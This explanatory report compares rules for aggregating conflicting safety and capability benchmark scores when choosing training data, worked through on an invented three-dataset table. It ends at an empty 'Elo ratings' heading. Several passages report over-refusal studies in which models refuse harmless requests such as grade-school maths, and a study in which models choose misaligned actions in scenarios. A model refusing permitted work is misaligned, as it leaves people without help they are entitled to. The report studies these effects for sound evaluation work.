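# Combining Conflicting Safety and Capability Benchmarks to Choose Training Data

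## The decision and the score table behind it

Developers train a large language model first on a very large body of text (pretraining) and then on smaller collections of example conversations and comparisons between answers (post-training). The data at each stage affect how much the model knows, how well it writes code, and whether it helps with dangerous requests or refuses harmless ones. Developers measure these qualities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a method of scoring the answers.

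A developer choosing one of several datasets can train a model on each and compare the scores. The same dataset rarely gives the best score on every benchmark. For example, one may give the best maths results and another the strongest resistance to misuse. An aggregation rule turns all the scores into one ranking, one winner or a shortlist. The familiar example is taking the average. Other rules are about as easy to defend, and they can select different datasets from the same scores.

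### From candidate datasets to scores

The developer fixes everything except the data, including the base model that every run starts from and the training recipe, which covers settings such as the training method, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. The developer then trains one model on each candidate dataset, runs the same benchmarks on every model with the same prompts and settings, and enters the results in a score table, with candidate datasets as rows and benchmarks as columns. Finally, the developer applies an aggregation rule, often without naming it, and keeps one dataset. Each row strictly describes a model, and it can stand for the dataset only because nothing else differed between the runs.

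In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from a course on post-training, Lambert lists the choice of data mix among the decisions that developers make from benchmark numbers. He estimates that a laboratory actively tries to improve its scores on about 50 evaluations, so a real score table can have dozens of columns.

For instruction data, meaning example requests with good answers, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, carried out this procedure in the open. They fine-tuned the same Llama 3.1 8B base model on each of several public datasets and ran 14 benchmarks, all of them for capability. SmolTalk beat Tulu on the overall average, 51.4 to 50.3, and on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, by more than nine points. Tulu was four points ahead on the coding benchmark HumanEval. Orca, the weakest of the public sets on average, had the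 highest score on two benchmarks. (The published rows for two others, GPQA and MuSR, are identical in every column, which looks like a copying slip, and anyone aggregating that table would count one set of results twice.)

Preference data consist of pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five such datasets, again on capability alone and with all training parameters constant. On the Llama model, a code-only set gave the best HumanEval score, 70.7 against 67.2 for the general-purpose TuluDPO, but it scored almost 13 points lower than TuluDPO on the science-reasoning benchmark ARC-C and came last of the five on overall average. On a Qwen model, HelpSteer came last instead. A score table therefore ranks datasets for one base model, and the order may differ for another.

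The same procedure applies to pretraining corpora but takes far more computing. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the amount and kind of text about AI systems in their training data. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, and developers often rely on small-scale trial runs because full runs need this much computing. The researchers asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, roughly 1% of the corpus, cut that to 9%, while average performance on seven capability benchmarks fell by at most four percentage points.

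In their results, the models' ranking also depended on whether they were tested before or after post-training. Before post-training, the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI chose misaligned actions most often, at 51%. After all four models received identical post-training, it chose them less often than the model trained on ordinary web text.

### Why safety and capability benchmarks disagree

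A common way to make a model safer is to fine-tune it on refusal data, which pair harmful requests with refusals. Because training on one kind of behaviour alters weights that the model also uses for other tasks, developers usually mix in general-purpose examples to preserve its other skills.

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how the choice of general-purpose data affects safety and general ability. They combined the same refusal set with OpenOrca, LIMA or UltraChat and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each mixture. The LIMA mixture gave the largest gain in safety and the largest loss of general ability. The OpenOrca mixture gave the smallest loss of ability, but a smaller gain in safety than LIMA.

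The number of examples may explain part of this. LIMA has only 1,030 examples, whereas the researchers drew 10,000 from each of the other two. If all 4,050 refusal examples went into every mixture, refusals made up about four-fifths of the LIMA mixture and under a third of the others. A second experiment supports this explanation. With 4,000 refusal examples in each mixture, increasing the number of OpenOrca examples from 4,000 to 20,000 reduced both the loss of ability and the safety gain.

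The size of the trade-off varied a lot between base models. The original Qwen model gave unsafe answers to 40% of the prompts in WildJailbreak, a benchmark of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), and solved 71% of a set of competition maths problems. Fine-tuning on refusals alone cut unsafe answers to almost zero and the maths score to 60%. Adding 12,000 OpenOrca examples raised the maths score by only one point, to 61%, and left unsafe answers at 16%. The extra data mattered far more for Llama. Refusals alone cut its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from 54 to 9, while the mixture of refusals and OpenOrca examples brought it up to 63.

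The conflict also depends on the training method. Mou and colleagues also trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The Qwen model they trained with LoRA on refusal data alone scored better on all seven of their safety and capability benchmarks than the one they fully fine-tuned on the mixture. A developer who can change the training method might therefore avoid some of the tradeoff between datasets, but the score table assumes the method is fixed.

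The trade-off also appears when a developer adds ordinary helpful data. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the Qwen2-7B base model on English conversations from OASST1, a public collection of human-written assistant dialogues, about 2–3% of which are toxic. They measured safety by having another language model rate the answers for "evil" on a scale from 0 to 100. As they trained on more of the data, up to the whole dataset, the model's score on MTBench, a test of following instructions in multi-turn conversation, rose from 38 to 67, and its evil score rose from about 0.5 to about 2.3.

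A rise of under two points on a 100-point scale is small next to a gain of 29, and the scores alone do not determine how much weight the rise should get. Much of the rise was also avoidable. The researchers took a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to the "evil" trait, ranked the training examples by how strongly they activated it, and kept the 5% that scored lowest. Training on that subset produced the same MTBench score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8. Adding such a subset to the candidates makes the choice easier than any aggregation rule could, but a developer does not always have one.

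### Over-refusal and conflicts within safety

Safety benchmarks also conflict with one another, most clearly because of over-refusal, which is when a model rejects harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a benchmark of harmful requests but is useless. Developers therefore add benchmarks of harmless requests, where refusals count as failures.

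Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced the habit to the wording of refusal data. A request for help making a fake testimonial video contains harmless parts, such as "can you help me" and "create a video", and training a model to refuse the request also teaches it to associate those parts with refusal. To test this, they had GPT-4o strip the harmful intent from each training request and then gave the model what remained. A Llama 3 model refused about 4% of these remainders before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone. Adding benign examples to the training mix lowered the rate to 71%, or 45% for paraphrases further from the original wording.

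They then held the refusal data constant and changed only the benign data. One version used about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction set, and the other used 248 examples built from the harmless remainders. The Alpaca version was modestly safer on all three benchmarks of harmful requests. On SORRY-Bench, for example, attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with 8.0% for the version with 248 matched examples. The matched version did better on all five benchmarks of benign requests, by much larger margins. It refused 1% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K, while the Alpaca version refused 96%. The benchmarks split the same way, three to five, on a Qwen model.

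A model that refuses to do arithmetic will fail a maths benchmark, so over-refusal can look like lost capability. Mou and colleagues read answers from models whose MMLU scores had collapsed and found that the models often refused benign instructions. Part of the apparent conflict between safety and capability may therefore be a conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering benign ones.

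The trade-off may not always hold. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 finished models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused benign requests and how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 41% of benign requests and still complied with 12% of harmful ones. However, the study compared models with different origins, rather than datasets under the same training recipe. The developer needs to know how a particular base model changes when the data change, and the experiments by Xue and colleagues address that question more directly.

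Even benchmarks meant to measure the same quality can disagree. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a Llama 8B model fine-tuned on GSM8K gave harmful answers much less often than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more often on BeaverTails-Intent. A developer who ran only one of these benchmarks would reach a firm conclusion about GSM8K that depended on which one they ran.

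### Benchmarks as voters

An election combines conflicting rankings into one result. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares AI leaderboards to elections, with models as candidates and tasks as voters. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed replacing the usual mean score with voting rules, and *Beyond Arrow* (2026) traces the idea of benchmarking as a search for consensus back to 2012. The parent field is social choice theory, the study of how to combine many preferences into one decision.

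Nearly all of this work ranks models. When the choice is between training datasets, the datasets are the candidates and the benchmarks are still the voters. The mathematics is unchanged, because it doesn't depend on what the rows of the table represent. Measured results are less certain to carry over, because models that share a base and a recipe may differ from one another in different ways than unrelated models do. Much of the leaderboard literature also uses "dataset" to mean a test set, which is a voter rather than a candidate.

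*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) gives precise definitions of ordinal and cardinal aggregation rules that apply directly here. Let *s*(*i*, *j*) be the score of candidate *i* on benchmark *j*, with higher scores better. Benchmark *j* ranks candidate *i* above candidate *k* when *s*(*i*, *j*) > *s*(*k*, *j*). An aggregation rule takes the whole table of scores as its input. The rule is ordinal if its result depends only on the benchmarks' rankings, so that any two tables with the same ranking on every benchmark give the same result. Otherwise it is cardinal, and the sizes of the scores can matter. Zhang and Hardt cite BigBench, which ranks models by average accuracy, as a cardinal system, and HELM, which compares two models by how often one ranks above the other, as an ordinal one.

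A cardinal rule requires a known conversion between points on different benchmarks, and there is no obvious one between exam knowledge and jailbreak resistance. An ordinal rule avoids this problem, but it ignores the size of a lead, so a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of thirty points.

The analogy is limited because benchmarks, unlike citizens, have no claim to an equal vote. The developer chooses which benchmarks to include, may include two that are nearly the same test, and may care about one result far more than the rest.

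### An invented example

This report compares the rules using an invented table that scores three candidate datasets, A, B and C, on seven benchmarks from 0 to 100, with higher always better. Published safety results are often rates of successful attacks or wrongful refusals, where lower is better, so a developer has to reverse them before combining them with other scores.

| Candidate dataset | Knowledge | Maths | Coding | Instruction following | Harmful-request refusal | Benign-request compliance | Jailbreak resistance |
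|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73 | 73 | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| B | 71 | 71 | 71 | 71 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 79 | 79 | 90 |

Dataset A scores highest on all four capability benchmarks, two points above B and three above C, but it is clearly the weakest on safety. B scores highest on refusing harmful requests and on answering benign ones, though only one point above C on each. C scores lowest on every capability benchmark but 30 points higher than B on jailbreak resistance.

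The example is simpler than real results. Four capability benchmarks would not normally agree to the exact point. Here the benchmarks of harmful and benign requests also rank the candidates in the same order, so over-refusal causes no conflict between them, and the safety benchmarks disagree only because of jailbreak resistance.

No dataset is dominated, meaning that no single rival beats it on every benchmark, so the developer cannot rule one out without weighing some benchmarks against others. With these scores, some reasonable rules pick A, some pick B and some pick C. If C's jailbreak score were 61 instead of 90, every benchmark would still rank the three datasets in the same order, so every ordinal rule would give the same result, but a cardinal rule might not.

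## Averaging scores

The default aggregation rule is the arithmetic mean. With *m* benchmarks, the mean score of candidate *i* is

mean(*i*) = [*s*(*i*, 1) + *s*(*i*, 2) + … + *s*(*i*, *m*)] / *m*

and the developer keeps the dataset with the highest value. In the invented table the means are 75.4 for C, 72.0 for B and 68.9 for A, so the developer keeps C.

Averaging assumes that a point is worth the same on every benchmark. C scores 12 points lower than A in total on the four capability benchmarks, 18 higher on harmful-request refusal and benign-request compliance combined, and 40 higher on jailbreak resistance. C trails B on six of the seven benchmarks, by six points in total, but its 30-point lead on jailbreak resistance gives it the higher average. C wins with any jailbreak resistance score above 66. If it scored 61, B would win, even though the ranking on each benchmark would stay the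 same.

Rofin and colleagues question whether a high score on one task can ever make up for a low score on another. The mean always allows this, since a point gained on one benchmark offsets a point lost on another. But how much a point represents depends on arbitrary choices in each benchmark's design. Doubling a test's length with easy questions that every model passes would halve the gaps between candidates, and so halve the benchmark's influence on the average. According to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), leading models score between 0.5 and 0.8 on the science exam GPQA but between 0.4 and 0.99 on HumanEval, so HumanEval has more influence on a raw average.

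### Rescaling between chance and a perfect score

The mildest correction allows for guessing. If random guessing earns *g* points out of 100, the rescaled score is

(*s* − *g*) / (100 − *g*)

so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect paper gives 1. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing pretraining datasets, calls this "centered accuracy" and averages it over 22 tasks, or over 53 in a longer version. *Recycling the Web* (2025) uses the 22-task version for its own comparison of pretraining data. Both rank datasets rather than finished models.

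If the knowledge benchmark in the invented table is a four-option multiple-choice exam, then *g* is 25, A's 73 becomes 0.64, and C's 70 becomes 0.60. The correction widens every gap between scores on that benchmark by a third, and it would double the gaps on a two-option test. The overall ranking stays the same, with C well ahead.

This method assumes that improving from random guessing to a perfect score is worth the same on every benchmark. The assumption is more plausible for exams than for safety tests, which often have no natural equivalent of guessing.

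Developers can use existing models as the end points instead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives the formula (*s* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*), where *f* is the score of a model that Reflection wants to match or exceed and *h* is the score of a stronger model that is its current target. One point is then worth 1 / (*h* − *f*), so if the two reference models are 10 points apart on coding and 40 points apart on jailbreak resistance, a point on coding counts as much as four on jailbreak resistance. Reflection used the total to compare variants of its model and as a metric to improve. It replaced the stronger reference model as better models appeared, and it warns that totals are comparable only when they use the same references.

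### Rescaling across the candidates

Min–max rescaling takes its end points from the candidates themselves:

(*s* − lowest candidate's score) / (highest candidate's score − lowest candidate's score)

The best candidate on each benchmark gets 1 and the worst gets 0. *TML-Bench* (2026) and *TabPFN-3* (2026) use this formula to combine results for models that analyse tables of data. Applying it to A, B and C gives the following results.

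| Candidate dataset | Each of the four capability benchmarks | Harmful-request refusal | Benign-request compliance | Jailbreak resistance | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The developer now keeps A, which had the lowest raw mean, and C falls from first to last. The ranking changes because the three candidates span only three points on each capability benchmark and 40 points on jailbreak resistance, but min–max rescaling gives both ranges a length of 1. One capability point therefore counts as much as about 13 points of jailbreak resistance. A beats C by 1 unit on each of four benchmarks and loses by a total of 2.8 units on the other three.

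The formula is justified only if the range of the candidates' scores measures how much a benchmark matters, and there is little reason to believe it does. If three datasets teach maths equally well, their maths scores will still differ slightly by chance, and rescaling will stretch that small difference to the full range from 0 to 1. The range also depends on which datasets the developer tried, so adding one candidate with a very low score can change how much each point on a benchmark counts.

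The z-score divides by the typical spread instead of the full range:

*z* = (*s* − mean of the candidates' scores) / standard deviation of the candidates' scores

*ScoringBench* (2026) averages z-scores to rank models for tabular data. A z-score depends less on the two extreme candidates than a min–max score does, but it still gives every benchmark the same spread. In the invented table, the average z-scores are 0.22 for A, 0.02 for B and −0.25 for C, so A ranks first again.

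### Averaging within categories first

Averaging all seven scores also favors A because four of the benchmarks measure capability. A developer can remove this advantage by averaging the scores within each category and then averaging the categories. Reflection does this for Beam, giving each category, such as safety or instruction following, equal weight regardless of how many benchmarks it contains.

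This makes little difference to the invented table with raw scores, where C leads B by 76.3 to 72.2, but it makes a large difference after min–max rescaling. A then scores 1 on capability and 0 on safety, for an average of 0.50. C scores 0 and 0.93, for an average of 0.47. B scores 0.33 and 0.75, for the highest average, 0.54. Simple averages can therefore select any of the three datasets, depending on two decisions that might appear only in a footnote to a published results table.

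The developer must also decide which category each benchmark belongs to. Benign-request compliance could reasonably count as a capability benchmark because it measures helpfulness. If the developer moves it to that category and repeats the min–max calculation, C scores highest at 0.57, followed by B at 0.55 and A at 0.40.

Balancing categories does not always matter this much. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of models on financial tasks, averages nine metrics, and the six graded by a language model make up two-thirds of the weight. Giving the graded and calculated metrics half the weight each produced almost the same ranking of 13 models, with a correlation of 0.97. Capability and safety scores conflict more often than two families of metrics for the same task, so a developer choosing alignment data has less reason to expect similar rankings under different weights.

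### The geometric mean

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the *m*th root:

GM(*i*) = [*s*(*i*, 1) × *s*(*i*, 2) × … × *s*(*i*, *m*)]^(1/*m*)

The geometric mean treats equal ratios as equal, so a rise from 40 to 80 on one benchmark counts as much as a rise from 5 to 10 on another. Multiplying all scores on a benchmark by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged, which is useful for quantities without a common maximum. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses the geometric mean for the energy that models consume, because a benchmark with more questions would otherwise dominate the total. In a simple sum of the energy figures, one coding benchmark out of seven accounted for about 27–36% of the variation between set-ups. With the geometric mean, each benchmark accounted for 9–20%. The study kept the arithmetic mean for accuracy.

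The geometric mean also makes very low scores harder to offset, because one value near zero pulls the product towards zero (*The Token Efficiency Index*, 2026). This seems useful for safety, since good maths results should not make up for badly failing a safety test. But the penalty is modest for ordinary scores. In the invented table, A scores 50 on jailbreak resistance, yet switching to the geometric mean lowers its average only from 68.9 to 68.3, and the order remains C, B, A.

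Combining the geometric mean with min–max rescaling is more drastic, because any dataset that comes last on even one benchmark gets a zero there and therefore an overall score of zero. A and C each come last on at least one benchmark, so B, which never does, wins with 0.44. *The Token Efficiency Index* replaces zeros with one billionth, which keeps the formula defined but would still leave A and C far behind B.

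The geometric mean is also difficult to use with safety results, because it needs a meaningful zero and developers can record the same result as either the rate of successful attacks or the rate of resistance to them. If the attack success rate falls from 2% to 1%, it halves, but resistance rises only from 98% to 99%, which barely changes the geometric mean.

The harmonic mean, *m* divided by the sum of 1/*s*, penalizes low scores even more heavily. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of how well models handle long texts, uses it to combine three category scores. A model with scores of 90, 90 and 30 has an arithmetic mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54. (The paper gives the harmonic mean as 50.6, which does not match its formula.) Yet the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means ranked the study's 26 models almost identically, and no model moved more than three places. Rofin and colleagues similarly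 found that the arithmetic and geometric means put the same seven models at the top of the language-understanding leaderboard GLUE. Models that do well on one task on such leaderboards tend to do well on the others, so most averages rank them similarly. The choice of mean matters more when candidates that score higher on one quality score lower on another.

### When one benchmark decides

Averages preserve the size of score differences, which rules that use only rankings discard, and they are easier to audit. Anyone with the score table can subtract one row from another, as above, and see which benchmarks produced the result.

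The first advantage is also the main weakness, since one benchmark with a wide spread can outweigh all the others. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, tested this with simulated scores for 20 systems on 20 tasks. They corrupted some of the tasks so that their scores ranked the systems in the reverse of the true order. Corrupting two to five tasks, depending on how far apart the systems were, made the mean put more than three-quarters of all pairs in the wrong order. A two-stage rule that used only rankings took 10 or 11 corrupted tasks to fail as badly. The test was hard on averages because the corrupted scores were drawn with a spread at least as wide as that of the genuine ones.

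The simulation had a true order, and its outlying tasks were wrong by design, but a developer looking at C's jailbreak score knows neither the true order nor whether the score is wrong. The 30-point lead may be the most important result in the table, or it may come from a faulty grader that marks C's evasive answers as refusals. Reading a sample of the answers would help more than changing the formula.

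The interquartile mean limits the influence of outliers by averaging only the scores between each candidate's lower and upper quartiles, which discards roughly the lowest and highest quarters. In the invented table, this removes A's 50 on jailbreak resistance and C's 90. Dropping extreme scores may suit a statistician protecting an estimate from freak results, but not a developer checking for a serious safety failure.

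With only seven benchmarks, the ranking also depends on how the developer computes quartiles. Interpolating between neighbouring scores gives interquartile means of 73 for C, 72 for A and 71 for B. If quartiles must be scores that actually occur in the row, B's two scores of 80 stay in the calculation and B wins with 74. The interquartile mean suits large collections of results better.

Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, had such a collection. They used ten algorithms to train policies, which are programs that choose the actions of a robot or a game character, on 114 datasets of recorded behaviour. The study ranks algorithms, so the algorithms are the candidates and the datasets act as benchmarks. The researchers rescaled each result so that random behaviour scored 0 and the "expert" behaviour in the dataset scored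 1. They then summarised the rescaled scores with the interquartile mean and with the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall from expert level:

gap = average of max(1 − *x*, 0)

Over all 57 datasets for continuous control, which covers tasks such as moving a robot arm, an algorithm called ACT had both the highest interquartile mean and the smallest optimality gap. On the subset from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, ACT still had the smallest optimality gap, but IQL had the highest interquartile mean. This may be because the interquartile mean leaves out an algorithm's worst results and gives credit for scores above expert level, which is 1, while the optimality gap includes every failure and gives no credit above 1. A developer who cares most about avoiding failures would do better with the optimality gap, provided there is a defensible target to measure it from.

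### Fitting all benchmarks to one scale

Statistical models can estimate the value of a point from data instead of fixing it in advance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. The research organisation Epoch AI uses their approach for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each AI model a single number. The central formula is

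expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

C_m is the capability of the model, D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, and the slope α_b describes how quickly scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. Models don't all need to be tested on the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports results for 264 models.

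The slopes convert gains in accuracy into gains in capability. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but moving from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. A given gain in accuracy on WeirdML is therefore evidence of a larger gain in capability than the same gain on ARC-AGI. The conversion also varies within a benchmark. Under the logistic formula, a rise from 90% to 95% represents nearly twice the gain in capability of a rise from 50% to 60%.

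These conversions depend on the assumed curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that other curves would fit the benchmark data about as well and would space the models differently. It accepts that the broad picture would stay the same, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the same models. The assumption that one number describes a model is a more serious problem for choosing a dataset. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is false. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a software-engineering benchmark and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires interpreting images. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the largest pattern in the scores behind the index accounted for only about half of the variation.

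A developer with three candidate datasets could not fit such a model from scratch, because three rows contain too little information to estimate the slopes. The developer could instead take the difficulties and slopes from a large public collection of model scores and estimate only the capability of each candidate. This assumes that changing the training data moves scores in the same proportions as the differences between unrelated public models. That assumption may not hold for refusal training, which can drastically lower one exam score while leaving other skills intact.

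None of the 59 benchmarks in the Epoch index measures safety, such as refusals or resistance to jailbreaks. One of them, Cybench, is a set of hacking challenges, so a dataset that made a model better at breaking into computers would raise the model's score. In the invented table, A would rank first on an index fitted to the four capability benchmarks, regardless of the scores in the other three columns.

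Adding safety benchmarks to the same fit would not solve this. *Safetywashing* (2024) computes a general capability score for each model and checks how safety benchmarks correlate with it. A strong positive correlation suggests that a benchmark mostly measures capability and so adds little. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the benchmark, which Epoch's formula cannot represent because it allows only positive slopes.

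Safety would also need more than one score. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 47% of the variation, while three explained 77%. One of the three was strictness in refusing. Stricter models tended to score higher on the other benchmarks in that group but lower on OR-Bench-Hard, which measures over-refusal, because they refuse more harmless requests. A developer who fitted one capability scale and three safety scales would have four numbers for each dataset instead of dozens, but would still have to decide how much of one to give up for another.

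## Counting pairwise wins: the Borda count and the Bradley–Terry model

Every kind of average requires a decision about how much a point on one benchmark is worth in points on another. A developer who cannot justify that decision can ignore the sizes of the scores and count how often each candidate dataset beats a rival. The Borda count adds up these wins, while the Bradley–Terry model uses them to estimate the probability that one dataset beats another. On a complete score table without ties, the two methods produce the same ranking.

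### The Borda count

On each benchmark, a candidate earns one Borda point for every rival it beats. With three candidates, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none.

| Candidate dataset | Four capability benchmarks | Harmful-request refusal | Benign-request compliance | Jailbreak resistance | Borda count | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 2 = 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 57% |
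| B | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 64% |
| C | 4 × 0 = 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 29% |

B wins because it never comes last, whereas A comes first four times and last three times. C had the highest raw average but finishes far behind. Its 30-point lead over B on jailbreak resistance earns it one more Borda point than B, the same advantage B gets from its one-point lead over C on harmful-request refusal.

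The mean win rate, which the HELM leaderboard uses, is the share of its comparisons that a candidate wins. With *n* candidates and *m* benchmarks, each candidate takes part in *m*(*n* − 1) comparisons, so

mean win rate(*i*) = Borda(*i*) / [*m*(*n* − 1)]

The divisor is 14 for all three datasets, so dividing does not change their order. A candidate's average rank is *n* − Borda(*i*)/*m*, which gives the same order. The three measures can disagree when there are ties or missing results, because developers may count a tie as half a win, as no win or as no comparison.

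All three put A second, although A beats each rival on four of the seven benchmarks and is therefore the Condorcet winner.

Researchers regularly use the Borda count to rank models. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) adopted it from Colombo and colleagues to rank 12 text-embedding models, which turn passages of text into lists of numbers for search and classification. Each of 132 tasks acted as a voter. Multilingual-mpnet-base came sixth with 830 points, ahead of multilingual-e5-small with 784, although its average score was lower, at 52.0 against 55.5. It beat rivals slightly more often but lost by wider margins.

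### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each candidate has a positive strength *s* and that

P(*i* beats *j*) = *s_i* / (*s_i* + *s_j*)

A candidate with twice its rival's strength wins two comparisons out of three. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that Ernst Zermelo devised the model for chess in the 1920s and that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so a developer can set one candidate's strength to 1. Results often appear as log-strengths, and subtracting one candidate's log-strength from another's gives the log-odds that the second beats the first.

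To fit the model to the invented table, the developer can treat each benchmark as one comparison between each pair. A beat B by 4 to 3, A beat C by 4 to 3, and B beat C by 6 to 1. If all these comparisons are independent, the probability of the observed results, called the likelihood, is

*L* = *s_A*⁸ *s_B*⁹ *s_C*⁴ / [(*s_A* + *s_B*)⁷ (*s_A* + *s_C*)⁷ (*s_B* + *s_C*)⁷]

The exponents in the numerator are the Borda counts, so the fit depends only on how many comparisons each candidate won, not on which rivals it beat.

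The best-fitting strengths make *L* as large as possible. Setting the derivative of log *L* with respect to each log-strength to zero gives one equation per candidate:

*W_i* = Σ_j *n_ij* *s_i* / (*s_i* + *s_j*)

Here *W_i* is the number of comparisons that candidate *i* won and *n_ij* is the number between *i* and *j*, which is 7 for every pair in the table. The right-hand side is the number of wins that the model predicts, so the fitted strengths reproduce each candidate's actual total. Rearranging the equation gives a procedure that a short program can repeat until the numbers settle:

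new *s_i* = *W_i* / Σ_j [*n_ij* / (*s_i* + *s_j*)]

If all strengths start at 1, the first update for A is 8 / (7/2 + 7/2) = 1.14. The updates for B and C are 9/7 = 1.29 and 4/7 = 0.57. Dividing all three by B's value keeps B at 1.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.889 | 1 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.849 | 1 | 0.376 |
| 3 | 0.830 | 1 | 0.365 |
| Final values | 0.816 | 1 | 0.361 |

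The log-strengths are 0 for B, −0.20 for A and −1.02 for C. The next table compares the probabilities from these strengths with the actual results.

| Comparison | Actual wins | Actual share | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 3 of 7 | 43% | 55% |
| A against C | 4 of 7 | 57% | 69% |
| B against C | 6 of 7 | 86% | 74% |

The fitted probabilities predict 7 × 0.551 + 7 × 0.735 = 9 wins for B, as required. But they give B a better than even chance against A, although A won four of their seven comparisons. This happens because B beat C six times, while A beat C only four times. The model uses a single strength to fit all of B's results, so B's success against C raises its predicted chance against A. If C had not been a candidate, A would have come first.

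When every pair has met equally often, the fitted order must match the order of total wins. If *i* has a higher fitted strength than *k*, then *i* has a better than even chance against *k* and a better chance than *k* against every other rival, so the model predicts more wins for *i*. Since predicted and actual totals are equal, *i* must have won more. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes this as a familiar result about balanced schedules in sport. A developer with a complete table can therefore get the Bradley–Terry ranking by counting wins, without fitting the model.

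### Unbeaten candidates and ties

Sometimes the Bradley–Terry model has no finite best-fitting strengths. If the developer used only the four capability benchmarks, A would beat B and C every time, and the likelihood would keep rising as A's strength grew without limit. The mathematician Lester Ford showed in 1957 that, in general, a finite solution exists only if the candidates cannot be split into two groups where one group won every comparison with the other. The condition also fails when one dataset comes last on every benchmark.

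In such cases the fitting program may stop at its iteration limit and print an arbitrary large number. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that one remedy is to penalize extreme strengths. Butler and Whelan instead rank candidates by their average probability of beating each rival, which remains well defined. On the capability benchmarks alone, this average would be 100% for A, 50% for B and 0% for C.

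The basic model also has no room for ties. The simplest repair counts a tie as half a win for each side. LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, has used this method, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). A more formal alternative, which the statistician Roger Davidson proposed in 1970, adds a parameter ν for how common ties are:

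P(*i* beats *j*) = *s_i* / (*s_i* + *s_j* + ν√(*s_i s_j*))

P(tie) = ν√(*s_i s_j*) / (*s_i* + *s_j* + ν√(*s_i s_j*))

A tie is then most likely between candidates of equal strength. Butler and Whelan note that counting half-wins breaks the model's statistical assumptions but can work well for estimating strengths.

Exact ties are rare in a score table, so the developer has to decide how small a gap counts as a tie. In *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies*, Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ranked 14 recommendation algorithms by treating each of 89 test datasets as one match. They ran each test with ten random seeds and declared a tie when the two algorithms' intervals (mean ± one standard deviation) overlapped.

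Deciding which gaps count as ties can change the winner. In the invented table, B and C are one point apart on six of the seven benchmarks. If the developer treats those gaps as ties worth half a point to each candidate, B's 6–1 win over C becomes a 4–3 win for C. The totals are then 8 for A, 7 for C and 6 for B, so A wins and B falls from first to last. Davidson's model gives the same order, because in a balanced comparison it also ranks candidates by wins plus half of ties.

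### Elo ratings

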